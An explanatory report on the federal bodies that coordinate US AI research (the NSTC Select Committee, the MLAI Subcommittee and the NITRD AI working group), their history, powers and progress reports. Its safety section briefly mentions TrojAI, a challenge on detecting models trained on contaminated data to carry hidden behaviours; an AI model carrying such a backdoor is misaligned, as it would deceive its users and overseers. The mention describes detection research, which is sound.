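# The NSTC Select Committee on AI and the NITRD AI R&amp;D Interagency Working Group

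## What are these bodies, and why were they created?

Three groups inside the executive branch of the US government coordinate federal research on artificial intelligence. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence consists of the senior officials who run the government's research agencies. Below it is the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (the MLAI Subcommittee), which consists of lower-ranking managers. The Artificial Intelligence Research and Development (R&D) Interagency Working Group (the AI working group) brings together technical staff from the agencies. The MLAI Subcommittee was created in 2016 and the other two in 2018. None of the three has a research budget, because the agencies hold the research money.

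### Research money and the case for coordination

Each US government agency pays for the research that serves its own mission, and there is no central research fund. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), an agency works out its R&D budget internally, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the White House budget office) revises and approves it, and the President sends it to Congress, which decides what to appropriate. "The federal R&D budget" is the sum of the agencies' figures. For fiscal year 2026 the President requested about $181.4 billion, with about 92% going to five agencies: the Department of Defense (62%), the National Institutes of Health (15%), the Department of Energy (9%), NASA (4%) and the National Science Foundation, or NSF (2%).

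This works well enough for research that belongs to one mission, but AI research spans many. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) gives examples from several agencies. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health was looking at machine learning for detecting cancer, the Departments of Energy and Veterans Affairs had a joint project on health data, and the General Services Administration, which handles the government's property and purchasing, was piloting a tool to predict regulatory compliance. When many agencies fund related work from separate budgets, two of them can pay for the same thing, or each can leave a gap because it assumes another will fill it. One agency may also own a dataset that another agency's researchers need.

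*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council's first national plan for AI research, put unclassified federal spending on AI-related R&D at roughly $1.1 billion in 2015 and argued that better coordination would get more out of it. The plan also argued that federal money does the most good where industry is unlikely to spend, because companies tend to underinvest in research whose benefits they can't keep to themselves. Directing money there requires knowing what all the agencies already fund. Two years later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that agencies were spending billions a year on AI and related technologies and that a greater return would require greater coordination, but it did not estimate what poor coordination had cost.

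The White House can't simply move the money. Michael Kratsios, who led its technology policy in 2018, told the news site FedScoop that getting agencies to put dollars into a particular research area was "a little trickier than you would imagine", and that the best method was strong signalling from the White House. Wright (2018) reproduces the interview in *A Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, a group that promotes computing research.

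### OSTP, the NSTC and NITRD

The signalling comes from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the President on science. Congress created it by law in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the previous advisory structure. According to *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Blevins, 2023), Congress gave this small office $7.96 million for fiscal year 2023, and it relies heavily on staff borrowed from other agencies. In February 2020, it had 21 career staff and 34 on loan.

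OSTP manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the executive branch coordinates science policy across agencies. President Clinton established the council by executive order on 23 November 1993, the latest in a line of interagency science bodies dating back to the Truman administration. The President chairs the NSTC, and its members include the Vice President, Cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies with large scientific responsibilities. In practice, Blevins reports, the President and Cabinet-level officials rarely attend its meetings, and OSTP and agency staff do the work. The NSTC has no appropriation of its own. The participating agencies cover its running costs, about $12 million in fiscal year 2010 and $18 million in 2018, and pay for research separately.

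The NSTC does most of its work in its lower layers. Its top-level committees cover broad fields such as technology, environment or homeland security. Each committee oversees subcommittees on narrower subjects, and a subcommittee may have interagency working groups, where agency specialists deal with one topic. Around 2020, the White House listed six such committees, plus two "special committees" outside the usual structure. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was one of the special committees, while the MLAI Subcommittee belonged to the Committee on Technology.

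Federal coordination of computing research predates the NSTC. Congress set up the forerunner of today's Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD) in the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991. NITRD, which Congress reauthorised in 2017, describes itself as one of the oldest and largest formal federal programmes for coordinating work across agencies.

People use "NITRD" loosely for several things. The programme is the computing research that the participating agencies fund. The NITRD Subcommittee, part of the NSTC, steers the programme and has working groups under it for particular areas. The National Coordination Office (NCO) is the permanent staff. It hosts the meetings and prepares the strategic plans and the annual reports to Congress. The agencies fund the NCO in proportion to their research spending, and contributed $4.4 million in fiscal year 2020.

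### 2016: a subcommittee, a report and a plan

On 3 May 2016 Ed Felten, a computer scientist then serving as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer at OSTP, announced a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. He wrote in the announcement, which appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), that the group would first meet the following week, follow advances in AI inside and outside government, and help coordinate federal activity. That activity included research, but Felten put much of his emphasis on using AI to improve government services, including in parts of government that have little to do with technology.

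The subcommittee's membership suited its broad brief. Twenty departments and agencies had seats, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, as did seven offices of the President's staff. Felten co-chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory.

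In October 2016 the subcommittee produced its main public work, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It drew on five public workshops and followed a request for public comment that received 161 responses. The report surveys policy questions and makes recommendations to agencies. It advised officials to start with the rules that already cover a product and ask whether they adequately address the risks AI adds, using self-driving cars and drones as examples. It also described an analysis in which the White House Council of Economic Advisers expected automation to hit lower-wage jobs hardest. Other chapters covered fairness, safety, cybersecurity and weapons. In the covering letter, John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match the breadth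 of human intelligence within 20 years, but that they expected machines to overtake people on more and more specific tasks.

The research agenda appeared in a companion volume by different authors. On 15 June 2016 the MLAI Subcommittee directed the NITRD Subcommittee to write a national strategic plan for AI research. NITRD then formed a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence to write the plan, led by Lynne Parker of the NSF and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Garris was also a member.

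This task force predates the AI working group, with which it is easily confused. In a footnote to the plan, the National Science and Technology Council acknowledged that several NITRD groups touched on AI but none was responsible for coordinating the agencies' AI investments. The first of the plan's two recommendations was to develop an implementation framework that would, among other things, support such coordination.

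### 2018: the Select Committee and the working group

On 10 May 2018, the Trump White House hosted a summit, Artificial Intelligence for American Industry, with more than 100 participants from government, universities, industrial laboratories and companies adopting AI. Kratsios announced the Select Committee in his speech there, and the White House chartered it the same day. OSTP, the NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research) would chair it jointly. FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* described the committee as part of the NSTC's technology committee, but the White House later listed it separately as a special committee.

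White House Office of Science and Technology Policy staff said only that the new committee would improve coordination. They described the existing MLAI Subcommittee as a community of practice for federal AI researchers that would continue under the committee's direction. But the two membership lists suggest a more specific reason for adding a committee. The charter gave seats to six senior research officials (three under secretaries and the directors of the NSF, DARPA and IARPA) and to four representatives of White House offices, including OMB. This group was more powerful than the MLAI Subcommittee of 2016 and much smaller. Since agencies write their own research budgets, an agreement among the officials in charge of those budgets, with the budget office taking part, presumably has more effect than one among their subordinates.

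The committee's charter and announcement are from May 2018, but some official descriptions, such as one from the Biden-era White House, date its creation to June, when it first met. The MLAI and NITRD subcommittees already existed by then. Their names and co-chairs appear in the opening pages of the 2016 research plan, and NITRD's history goes back to 1991. The common mistake that the committee created them comes from press coverage of the June meeting. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* says the members "established two subcommittees", MLAI and NITRD. The White House's own account, which Wright quotes, says the members discussed how they would guide other NSTC groups such as the MLAI Subcommittee, and it describes only the AI working group as newly established.

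The two subcommittees got new work in June 2018. The MLAI Subcommittee became responsible for carrying out the Select Committee's decisions, with new co-chairs from OSTP, the NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy. The NITRD Subcommittee was to set up the working group. There was a good deal of continuity in the people involved. Jim Kurose, OSTP's new co-chair of the MLAI Subcommittee, had co-chaired the NITRD Subcommittee in 2016, and Matheny, who had helped lead the task force, now sat on the Select Committee.

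OSTP and the Select Committee approved the AI working group on 27 June 2018. NITRD presented the decision as carrying out a recommendation of the 2016 plan and thus filling the gap noted in the plan's footnote. The first co-chairs were Henry Kautz, who held the NSF post that Parker had held in 2016, and Jeff Alstott, a programme manager at IARPA. The group still exists and has 32 participating agencies, but since the autumn of 2026 NITRD has listed it as the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group. The new name reflects a change in terminology. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for AI.

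The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018) records that the Select Committee gave instructions to both groups below it at its second meeting, on 30 November 2018. The AI working group was to draft a new edition of the 2016 plan and a way to track what agencies did about it.

### From executive order to statute

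At first, the Select Committee was based only on a three-page charter that was due to expire on 31 December 2020. Its standing rose on 11 February 2019, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019). The order launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy for AI research and use, and made the Select Committee its coordinator. It also directed the heads of agencies that fund AI research to make AI a research priority and to report each year, through NITRD, how they planned to do so and how much they expected to spend.

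The order provided no new money. Agency heads were to budget whatever amount was "appropriate" to the priority, within what Congress gave them. The annual reporting requirement was firmer, because agencies had to name the programmes concerned and give a figure for each.

Congress then wrote much of this into law through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the AI Initiative Act), which took effect on 1 January 2021, the day after the Select Committee's original charter was due to expire. Its core provisions are now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* subchapter. The act required the President to run a National Artificial Intelligence Initiative and the director of OSTP to provide it with a support office and an interagency committee.

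On 12 January 2021, eight days before the end of Trump's first term, OSTP opened the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office (NAIIO). It was to be the White House's central hub for AI research and policy, serving both federal agencies and outsiders. The White House announced at the same time that the Select Committee, "expanded and made permanent", would serve as the interagency committee under the Act.

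Congress set the whole Initiative to end ten years after 1 January 2021, so "permanent" overstates the Select Committee's status. The provisions on the interagency committee also do not mention the Select Committee by name. They allow the director of OSTP to "establish or designate" a committee, which seems to leave a later director free to give the role to another body.

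## How is the work divided among them?

In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council described a division of work by rank, in which the Select Committee sets the direction, the MLAI Subcommittee turns it into plans, and the AI working group supplies the technical expertise.

| Group | Who sits on it | Main work | Body above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select Committee | Under secretaries, agency directors, White House offices | Advice on priorities, clearance of documents | NSTC |
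| MLAI Subcommittee | Agency AI leaders and administrators | Following the field, sharing practice, carrying out the Select Committee's decisions | Committee on Technology and Select Committee |
| AI working group | Programme managers and technical experts | Drafting, public comments, programme inventories, spending data | NITRD Subcommittee, with assignments from the other two groups |

### The Select Committee

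In the charter of May 2018, the National Science and Technology Council gave the Select Committee five functions:

- help agencies plan and coordinate their AI research and keep each other informed;
- identify priorities that cut across agencies, including research critical to national security, and advise the NSTC on them;
- encourage agency programmes, including partnerships with universities and companies, that support competitiveness and jobs;
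- look for ways to improve federal datasets and to open government data and computing power to outside researchers;
- coordinate with other NSTC committees and help the groups it sponsors get their documents through NSTC clearance, the review that comes before publication in the council's name.

The Select Committee's three co-chairs (OSTP, the NSF and DARPA) can jointly add seats for other agencies to the original ten. The committee can also take occasional advice from private-sector groups, within the limits of the federal law on advisory committees.

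The Select Committee's members included the NSF's director, who runs an independent agency, and an under secretary from each of the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments, one or more levels below the Cabinet secretary. The National Science and Technology Council's 2019 account slightly overstates their rank by describing the members as the heads of the departments and agencies mainly responsible for AI research.

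### The MLAI Subcommittee

The MLAI Subcommittee reports to both the NSTC's Committee on Technology and the Select Committee, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). This is probably because the subcommittee is two years older than the Select Committee, which began using it to carry out its work but left it under the Committee on Technology.

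Official descriptions of the subcommittee's job have also changed. In 2019 its duties included fulfilling the Select Committee's requests, maintaining the national AI research plan, and dealing with policy issues in testing, standards and education. By November 2024 the description was softer, and the duties were to follow the state of the art in government, industry and other countries, watch for technical milestones, help agencies share good practice in using AI, and consult on research priorities.

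In November 2024 it had five co-chairs, two from OSTP and one each from the NSF, NIST and the Department of Energy. Besides the main research funders, its members included the Food and Drug Administration, the Patent and Trademark Office and the State Department. Four seats were vacant, including those of the National Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation.

### The AI working group

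NITRD's working groups meet monthly, hold an annual planning meeting and write technical plans. As of March 2025, NITRD credited the AI working group with coordinating three requests for public comment on federal AI plans, in 2018, 2022 and 2025. It also credited the group with coordinating workshops in 2019 on AI in cybersecurity and radio spectrum management.

The group's most practical product for outsiders is probably the AI Research Program Repository (April 2024), a searchable directory of more than 220 federal grant programmes. Researchers can filter it by agency, by topic in the national plan, and by whether a programme supports the foundations of AI or its use in a field such as materials discovery. The group also reports federal spending on AI research, and NITRD publishes the figures in its annual budget supplement.

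In practice, the working group and the MLAI Subcommittee overlap. Faisal D'Souza of the NCO was the group's technical coordinator and also the subcommittee's executive secretary. Nikunj Oza co-chaired the group and was one of NASA's two representatives on the subcommittee.

### What the AI Initiative Act changed

In section 9413 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, Congress set firmer duties than those in the charter. It required an Interagency Committee to coordinate federal AI programmes, and the Select Committee took on that role in January 2021.

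Congress made the director of OSTP a permanent co-chair. The director chooses the other chair, which rotates each year among the Department of Commerce, the NSF and the Department of Energy. DARPA, one of the three chairs under the charter, is not in the rotation but can still be a member.

The statutory duties are also more specific. The committee must coordinate education and workforce training as well as research. It had until 1 January 2023 to write a strategic plan, which it must update at least every three years. The plan must include metrics for judging how agencies carry out the initiative. Each year the committee must propose to OMB a coordinated AI budget intended to balance funding across the initiative, and send a spending report to 15 committees of Congress.

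NAIIO is the secretariat for this arrangement. Congress gave it four duties: to support the Interagency Committee and an outside advisory committee, to act as the point of contact on federal AI activities, to consult the public, and to spread the initiative's results across government. None of these duties gives it authority over agencies, but it had influence through its staff. In 2024, its representatives on the MLAI Subcommittee, Diane Staheli and Travis Hoppe, were the subcommittee's two OSTP co-chairs.

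Official sources differ on who directs the AI working group. In 2019 the National Science and Technology Council placed it under the NITRD Subcommittee but had it report to the MLAI Subcommittee. NITRD's web page for the group first describes it as supporting activities assigned by the Select Committee and the MLAI Subcommittee, and later as directed by NAIIO and the NITRD Subcommittee.

These accounts are compatible if the NITRD Subcommittee houses the group, the two AI committees give it assignments, and NAIIO passes on requests from the White House. That reading is an inference, though, and an agency official could not tell from these descriptions whose request comes first.

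### Two updates of the national plan

The national AI research plan is the clearest example of the groups working together. In August 2018 the Trump administration directed the Select Committee to update the 2016 edition. According to NITRD, the NCO asked for public comments on the committee's behalf on 26 September, and it received nearly 50 responses. Agencies that fund AI research made separate assessments.

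The Select Committee told the AI working group in November 2018 to draft the new edition, although the MLAI Subcommittee was officially described as responsible for creating and maintaining the plan. All three groups reviewed the comments. Under the charter, the Select Committee was responsible for helping the finished document through NSTC clearance. The cover names the Select Committee as author, and Michael Kratsios, then the President's deputy assistant for technology policy, signed the covering letter on 21 June 2019.

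The revision took about nine months and was fairly modest. The drafters kept the 2016 text almost unchanged and put new material in shaded boxes above it. No commenter asked to drop any of the seven original strategies, and many wanted closer work with the private sector, so the drafters added an eighth strategy on partnerships.

By the next update, Congress as well as the White House had requested a plan. The working group coordinated a call for comments in February 2022, and the new edition appeared in May 2023, four months after the Act's deadline. The National Science and Technology Council described it as a publication of the AI working group in collaboration with the MLAI Subcommittee and the Select Committee. The main structural change was a ninth strategy, on international collaboration.

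### What power do the groups have?

Under its 2018 charter, the Select Committee can "facilitate", "advise", "encourage" and "identify opportunities", but it has no authority to make an agency start, stop or pay for a project. Similarly, in the 2019 edition of the national plan, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that it was setting an expectation for the government's overall AI research portfolio and not defining research agendas for individual agencies.

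The committee's strongest formal power, which Congress added, is to propose a coordinated budget. But OMB can change that proposal, and Congress can ignore what OMB sends it. For fiscal year 2026, for example, the NSF asked to merge its education account into its main research account, and Congress kept the two separate, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

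White House priorities can still shift funding, at least within a budget request. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked to cut NIST's total budget by 54%, from $1,847 million to $854 million, but to raise funding for its AI measurement and standards work from $56 million to $73 million. NIST linked almost all of the increase to the President's AI Action Plan of July 2025. This is some evidence that a presidential priority can protect AI funding when other research is cut, but this priority came from the President's plan, and Congress makes the final decision.

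The White House also tells agencies more directly what to put in their budgets, by issuing a yearly statement of research priorities. The statement for fiscal year 2028 is National Science and Technology Memorandum 5, according to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026). An interagency committee can influence such a memorandum, but the White House can send it to agencies without going through the committee.

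Some of the sharpest outside criticism concerns money and staff more than committee structure. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, recommended in 2021 that federal funding for AI research double each year to reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026. Representative Foushee, a Democrat, cited that target in a letter calling for science funding to be restored. She acknowledged that Congress had rejected the President's "drastic cuts" for 2026, but argued that agencies would still get less than they needed to keep the country competitive.

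That year, the administration requested $2.8 billion for AI research across the NITRD agencies. The two figures may not cover the same activities, but different definitions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gap is still weak evidence about the committees, because none of them could have supplied the missing money.

House members raised a related criticism when Kratsios testified as OSTP director in January 2026. According to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026), Democrats asked how the mass departure of federal employees would affect the AI Action Plan, and several members doubted that the 2026 budget request would give agencies enough money to carry out the plan. In his prepared testimony, Kratsios (2026) reported "tremendous progress" on all the plan's priorities over the previous six months.

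Congress provided for regular outside scrutiny of the coordination by creating the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee in the AI Initiative Act. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. Its duties include reviewing progress against the metrics in the strategic plan and advising on the initiative's management. Its advice goes to the President and NAIIO, and the Interagency Committee must consider it but need not follow it.

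### The position since 2025

President Trump's second administration has run its AI strategy mainly through OSTP. An executive order of 23 January 2025 called for an AI Action Plan and put three White House officials in charge of it: the President's science adviser, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and the National Security Advisor. On 6 February the NCO invited public comments on the plan, according to the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). It did so on behalf of OSTP, whereas it had made the 2018 request on behalf of the Select Committee.

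The request for comments drew more than 10,000 responses, and the White House released the Action Plan on 23 July 2025. OSTP led the plan's development and oversees its implementation, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). NITRD lists the request for comments among the activities the working group coordinated.

The government also began to replace the 2023 research plan. In April 2025 the NCO, again acting for OSTP, asked the public how to rewrite "the previous administration's" plan, with particular attention to research that industry is unlikely to fund. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set a deadline of 29 May for responses. The Action Plan then recommended that OSTP lead publication of the new edition.

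There is no sign that the new edition has appeared. NITRD's web page *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* still referred to it in the future tense in March 2026, and the White House list of OSTP news from 22 May to 29 October 2026 does not include it. Congress requires an update at least every three years, and the last one came out in May 2023, so the new edition was due by May 2026.

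The MLAI and NITRD subcommittees jointly wrote the 2024 budget supplement, which had NAIIO in its title. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published in May, names only the NITRD Subcommittee as author. It does not mention the Select Committee, the MLAI Subcommittee, the AI working group or NAIIO, although it also serves as the annual report that the AI Initiative Act requires from the Interagency Committee.

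This omission does not prove that the White House abolished any of them. The 2024 supplement had a long chapter on the activities of NITRD's working groups. The 2026 supplement has no such chapter, so the AI working group's absence is part of a general shortening. NITRD still listed that group in autumn 2026, under its new Super Intelligence name. The 2026 supplement also lists participating agencies without naming their representatives or any subcommittee chairs. The only NSTC officers it names are Kratsios, as chair, and Lisa Friedersdorf of OSTP, as executive director. Friedersdorf was acting executive director under President Biden.

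NAIIO's public profile has shrunk. NITRD's page for the working group refers readers to AI.gov for information about the office. By October 2026 that site had become *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, and its menu linked to the Action Plan and education initiatives but not to NAIIO. The AI Initiative Act still requires the office to exist. The House Science Committee has been considering whether to reauthorise the Act, which would give Congress an occasion to change that requirement.

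In autumn 2026 the White House created another AI body, the Super Intelligence Force. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), its task is to carry out the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the White House and six leading AI developers. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, could let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The task force therefore deals with how companies manage the risks of their own systems, while the older groups coordinate federally funded research.

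The evidence that the Select Committee and the MLAI Subcommittee are still active is older than the evidence for the working group. The MLAI Subcommittee published a list of its members in November 2024, under President Biden. In March 2025, NITRD still described both bodies as giving the working group assignments, but the new administration was only two months old and the description may have been left over from the previous one. OSTP's news from late May to late October 2026 includes no announcement of a Select Committee meeting, though such a committee can meet without announcing it.

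## What did the 2016–2019 Progress Report show?

Two progress reports are the main public account of what federal AI research has achieved. OSTP released the first, NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, on 20 November 2019. It shows that many agencies were funding AI research and that some projects went well. It is much weaker evidence of whether the whole effort was succeeding, because it consists of examples the agencies picked themselves. The second report, from July 2024, has the same basic weakness.

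### Who compiled the report, and its three messages

NITRD's National Coordination Office published the 40-page report, and NSF staff who funded much of the research it covers helped write it. Henry Kautz, who co-chaired the AI working group and ran the NSF division that funds much of the agency's AI research, wrote in an email that his division and its parent directorate were "deeply involved" in creating the report. The email appears in *Federal Progress Report on Advancing AI R&D* (2019), a post by UCD4IDS, a data science institute at the University of California, Davis.

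In the press release that Kautz forwarded, OSTP called the report the "first periodic compilation" of federal AI research under the national strategy. "Compilation" is a fair description, since a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *Feds Advancing AI R&D, OSTP Report Finds* describes the contents as "highlights" that offer "a glimpse" of the government's work.

NITRD summarises the report in three messages:

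- the government is investing in a wide range of new AI ideas that could transform the field;
- the country benefits from having many agencies invest in AI, each for its own mission;
- federal investments have produced "impactful breakthroughs that are revolutionizing our society for the better".

A list of examples is enough to support the first message and partly supports the second. The third is about effects on society, so it needs evidence of what changed once people used the results.

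### The eight strategies

The report's yardstick was the national AI research plan of June 2019, with its eight strategies, including the new one on public-private partnerships.

The table gives one example for each strategy. Most come from the second report, the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), which kept all eight strategies and added a ninth.

| Strategy | Example | Agency | Report |
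|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-term research | Algorithm to detect an age-related eye disease | National Institutes of Health | 2019 |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | CoralNet, a free tool that helps people classify images of coral reefs | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, NSF | 2024 |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | Designing Accountable Software Systems, joint research by computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists | NSF | 2024 |
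| 4. Safety and security | Assured Autonomy, methods for checking that self-driving vehicles and aircraft are safe | DARPA | 2024 |
| 5. Shared datasets and test environments | Bridge2AI, medical datasets prepared for use with AI | National Institutes of Health | 2024 |
| 6. Benchmarks and standards | Inventory of 42 testbeds that agencies have made available | Several | 2024 |
| 7. Workforce needs | ASPIRE, a platform for training staff in AI | Department of Veterans Affairs | 2024 |
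| 8. Public-private partnerships | International Summit for AI in Health Care | Department of Veterans Affairs | 2024 |
| 9. International collaboration (added in 2023) | Joint projects with Australia on responsible and equitable AI | NSF | 2024 |

Most of these strategies have no natural endpoint, so an agency can show progress on long-term research simply by funding some. Under the long-term research strategy, Edwards (2019), in *White House Issues Progress Report on Federal Investments to Push AI R&D*, highlights the eye-disease algorithm, the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI to help first responders, and DARPA's AI Next campaign. AI Next was a broad effort to develop new AI methods, while the other two applied AI to particular tasks.

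According to *White House Releases Updated Strategic Plan for AI R&D*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the 2019 plan noted that much of the progress on long-term research since 2016 had been in narrow applications, and that general-purpose AI would need sustained investment in core areas such as commonsense reasoning and planning. A count of successful applications would therefore not measure much of what the strategy was meant to achieve.

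Some useful findings in the 2019 report are discouraging. Federal Times' *Can the federal government be sure its AI isn't biased* (2019) describes an NSF-funded study of fairness criteria, the rules developers impose on an algorithm so that it treats groups of people equally. The researchers found that these rules generally don't improve people's well-being over time and can harm it. For example, if a lender approves more loans to a disadvantaged group to meet such a rule, borrowers who can't repay could end up with worse credit records.

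The report also featured DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which aimed to develop AI systems that give reasons for their decisions. In one demonstration, a system identified a bird in a picture as a downy woodpecker and explained that the bird was black and white with a red spot on its crown. A second neural network, trained together with the image classifier, generated the explanation. OSTP argued that such explanations help people spot and correct errors. But one correct description of a woodpecker doesn't show that the classifier relied on those features, and people could trust a system too much if its explanations are plausible but wrong.

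### What counted as safety and security

The two reports used "safety and security" for several problems, mainly making AI systems reliable, defending them against attack, and using AI to protect other things.

An NSF project in the 2019 report tested defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that an attacker has altered so that a neural network misclassifies them. The NSF-funded researchers attacked several defences and broke some of them. According to Federal Times, OSTP concluded that AI security would be "a long-lasting problem".

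That year DARPA was also starting Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme on the same problem. DARPA (2019) wanted defences that would work against a broad range of attacks, and one model was the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. The researchers were to start with image recognition and move on to video, audio and systems with several sensors. By 2024 the programme had released a virtual testbed, a benchmark dataset and training materials. The National Science and Technology Council lists GARD under shared datasets (Strategy 5), so a count of only the Strategy 4 projects will miss it. The entry does not give results for the defences.

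The Department of Energy's security project in the 2019 report applied AI to cybersecurity rather than making AI itself secure. Earlier systems for detecting anomalies had raised too many false alarms, so its researchers built a better one using more sensor data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

Assured Autonomy is the clearest example of research on reliability. DARPA (2020) was looking for mathematically verifiable ways to show that air, land and underwater vehicles controlled by machine learning were acceptably safe. After the first 18 months it reported only "early signs of progress". The 2024 report includes a firmer result. In eight test flights in commercial airspace, a system that warns landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway gave no false alarms and missed no objects.

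That is encouraging, but eight flights are too few to rule out an error rate far too high for routine use of a safety device. If each flight counts as one independent trial, a system that made an error on 31% of flights would still have about a 5% chance of completing eight without an error (0.69^8 ≈ 0.05).

The 2024 report lists safety work at 11 agencies. Besides the runway system, it includes:

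- a DARPA model that detects manipulated video, for example when a speaker's lips are slightly out of step with the voice, with an average precision of nearly 90%;
- TrojAI, a public challenge that NIST runs for IARPA, to find ways of detecting whether someone has trained a model on contaminated data that could give it hidden behaviours;
- NASA research on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what its designers specified;
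- Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which the NSF funds together with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and which requires rigorous evidence for any claim that a system is safe;
- the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up to support the development of safe AI, with a consortium of more than 200 members.

Other entries cover privacy, including a research network run by the Department of Energy and the NSF that studies ways to learn from sensitive data without exposing it. The safety chapter also covers policy work, such as guidance on how companies that make synthetic DNA should screen orders for dangerous sequences.

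In most of these entries, safety means that a system does a defined job correctly, resists tampering or protects personal data. No entry describes research on how people would keep control of an AI system more capable than they are, although the 2016 national plan had included that kind of long-term safety among its research needs. TrojAI and the NSF programme come closest, since hidden behaviour and proof of safety would matter for very capable systems too. The report leaves out classified work and some smaller projects, so agencies may have funded such research without it being listed.

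### How the reports match agencies to strategies

According to Edwards, the 2019 report summarises the investments of 23 federal entities across the eight strategies. The 2024 report summarises those of 21 entities across nine strategies in a grid, where an X means "some level of effort". Long-term research has the most marks, at 18, while safety and security ties with standards and benchmarks for the fewest, at 11. The NSF and NIST have a mark for every strategy, and the FBI has one only for long-term research.

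The grid doesn't show how much work each agency did. DARPA gets a single mark for all its safety research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, gets the same mark for holding a public consultation on AI accountability, which drew 1,476 comments. The Department of Veterans Affairs gets one for evaluating how to build safety into its existing framework for trustworthy AI.

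The number of entities depends partly on how the count divides up the government. The 2024 count, for example, separates DARPA from the rest of the Defense Department and splits the Department of Energy in two. The drop from 23 entities to 21 therefore doesn't show that agencies gave up AI research.

### What a reader can infer

The reports are good evidence that particular projects existed and that the agencies thought them worth showing. They also contain some measurements. The National Science and Technology Council reports that DARPA's video model beat earlier models trained by a similar method, and that software from another DARPA programme flew a real F-16 fighter over several days. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's lightning forecasts were already widely used to make decisions about outdoor events, aviation and wildfires.

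These results are all for single projects, and none covers a whole strategy. NITRD's summary of the 2019 report gives no baseline, target or cost for any of the eight strategies. The 2024 report charts total AI research spending from fiscal year 2018 to 2024, but the chart doesn't divide the money by strategy, so readers can't tell from it what share went to safety.

Federal Times found a similar lack of detail in the 2019 report's individual entries. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, said it was "applying and extending" its existing tools to prevent AI from treating people unfairly, but didn't explain how it had applied them or how it judged whether they worked. The newspaper called the report "glowing" and found little in it about what the government would do next.

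Both reports include bad news about AI technology, such as the broken defences and the harmful fairness rules, but less about the government's own programmes. In the conclusion to the 2024 report, the National Science and Technology Council celebrates accomplishments and calls for continued support, but names no project that failed or that an agency stopped because it wasn't working. Some high-risk research ought to fail, and readers who see mostly the successes can't work out the success rate or whether agencies move money away from disappointing projects.

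The results are also hard to connect to the national plans. The NSF has supported the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, since 1975, and Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold, its system for predicting those structures. This example is a strong argument for public research funding, and it fits the third message of the 2019 report better than most of the others. But the funding began four decades before the first national AI plan, so neither the plan nor the committees were responsible for it. Many of the newer projects also serve an agency's ordinary mission, and the agency might well have funded them without the plans.

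### What changed in the 2020–2024 report

The examples under the new ninth strategy, on international collaboration, range from shared research funding to exchanges of information. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security arranged quarterly meetings with its Swedish counterpart on protecting critical infrastructure. The National Institutes of Health funds African-led research centres that apply AI to health problems.

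The emphasis also changed. The 2019 report is about "advancing" AI research, and its summary opens with American leadership. The 2024 report is about advancing "trustworthy" AI, and its first sentence is about managing risks as well as seizing opportunities. The first strategy now called for "fundamental and responsible" research. Boxes throughout the 2024 report describe work under Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI.

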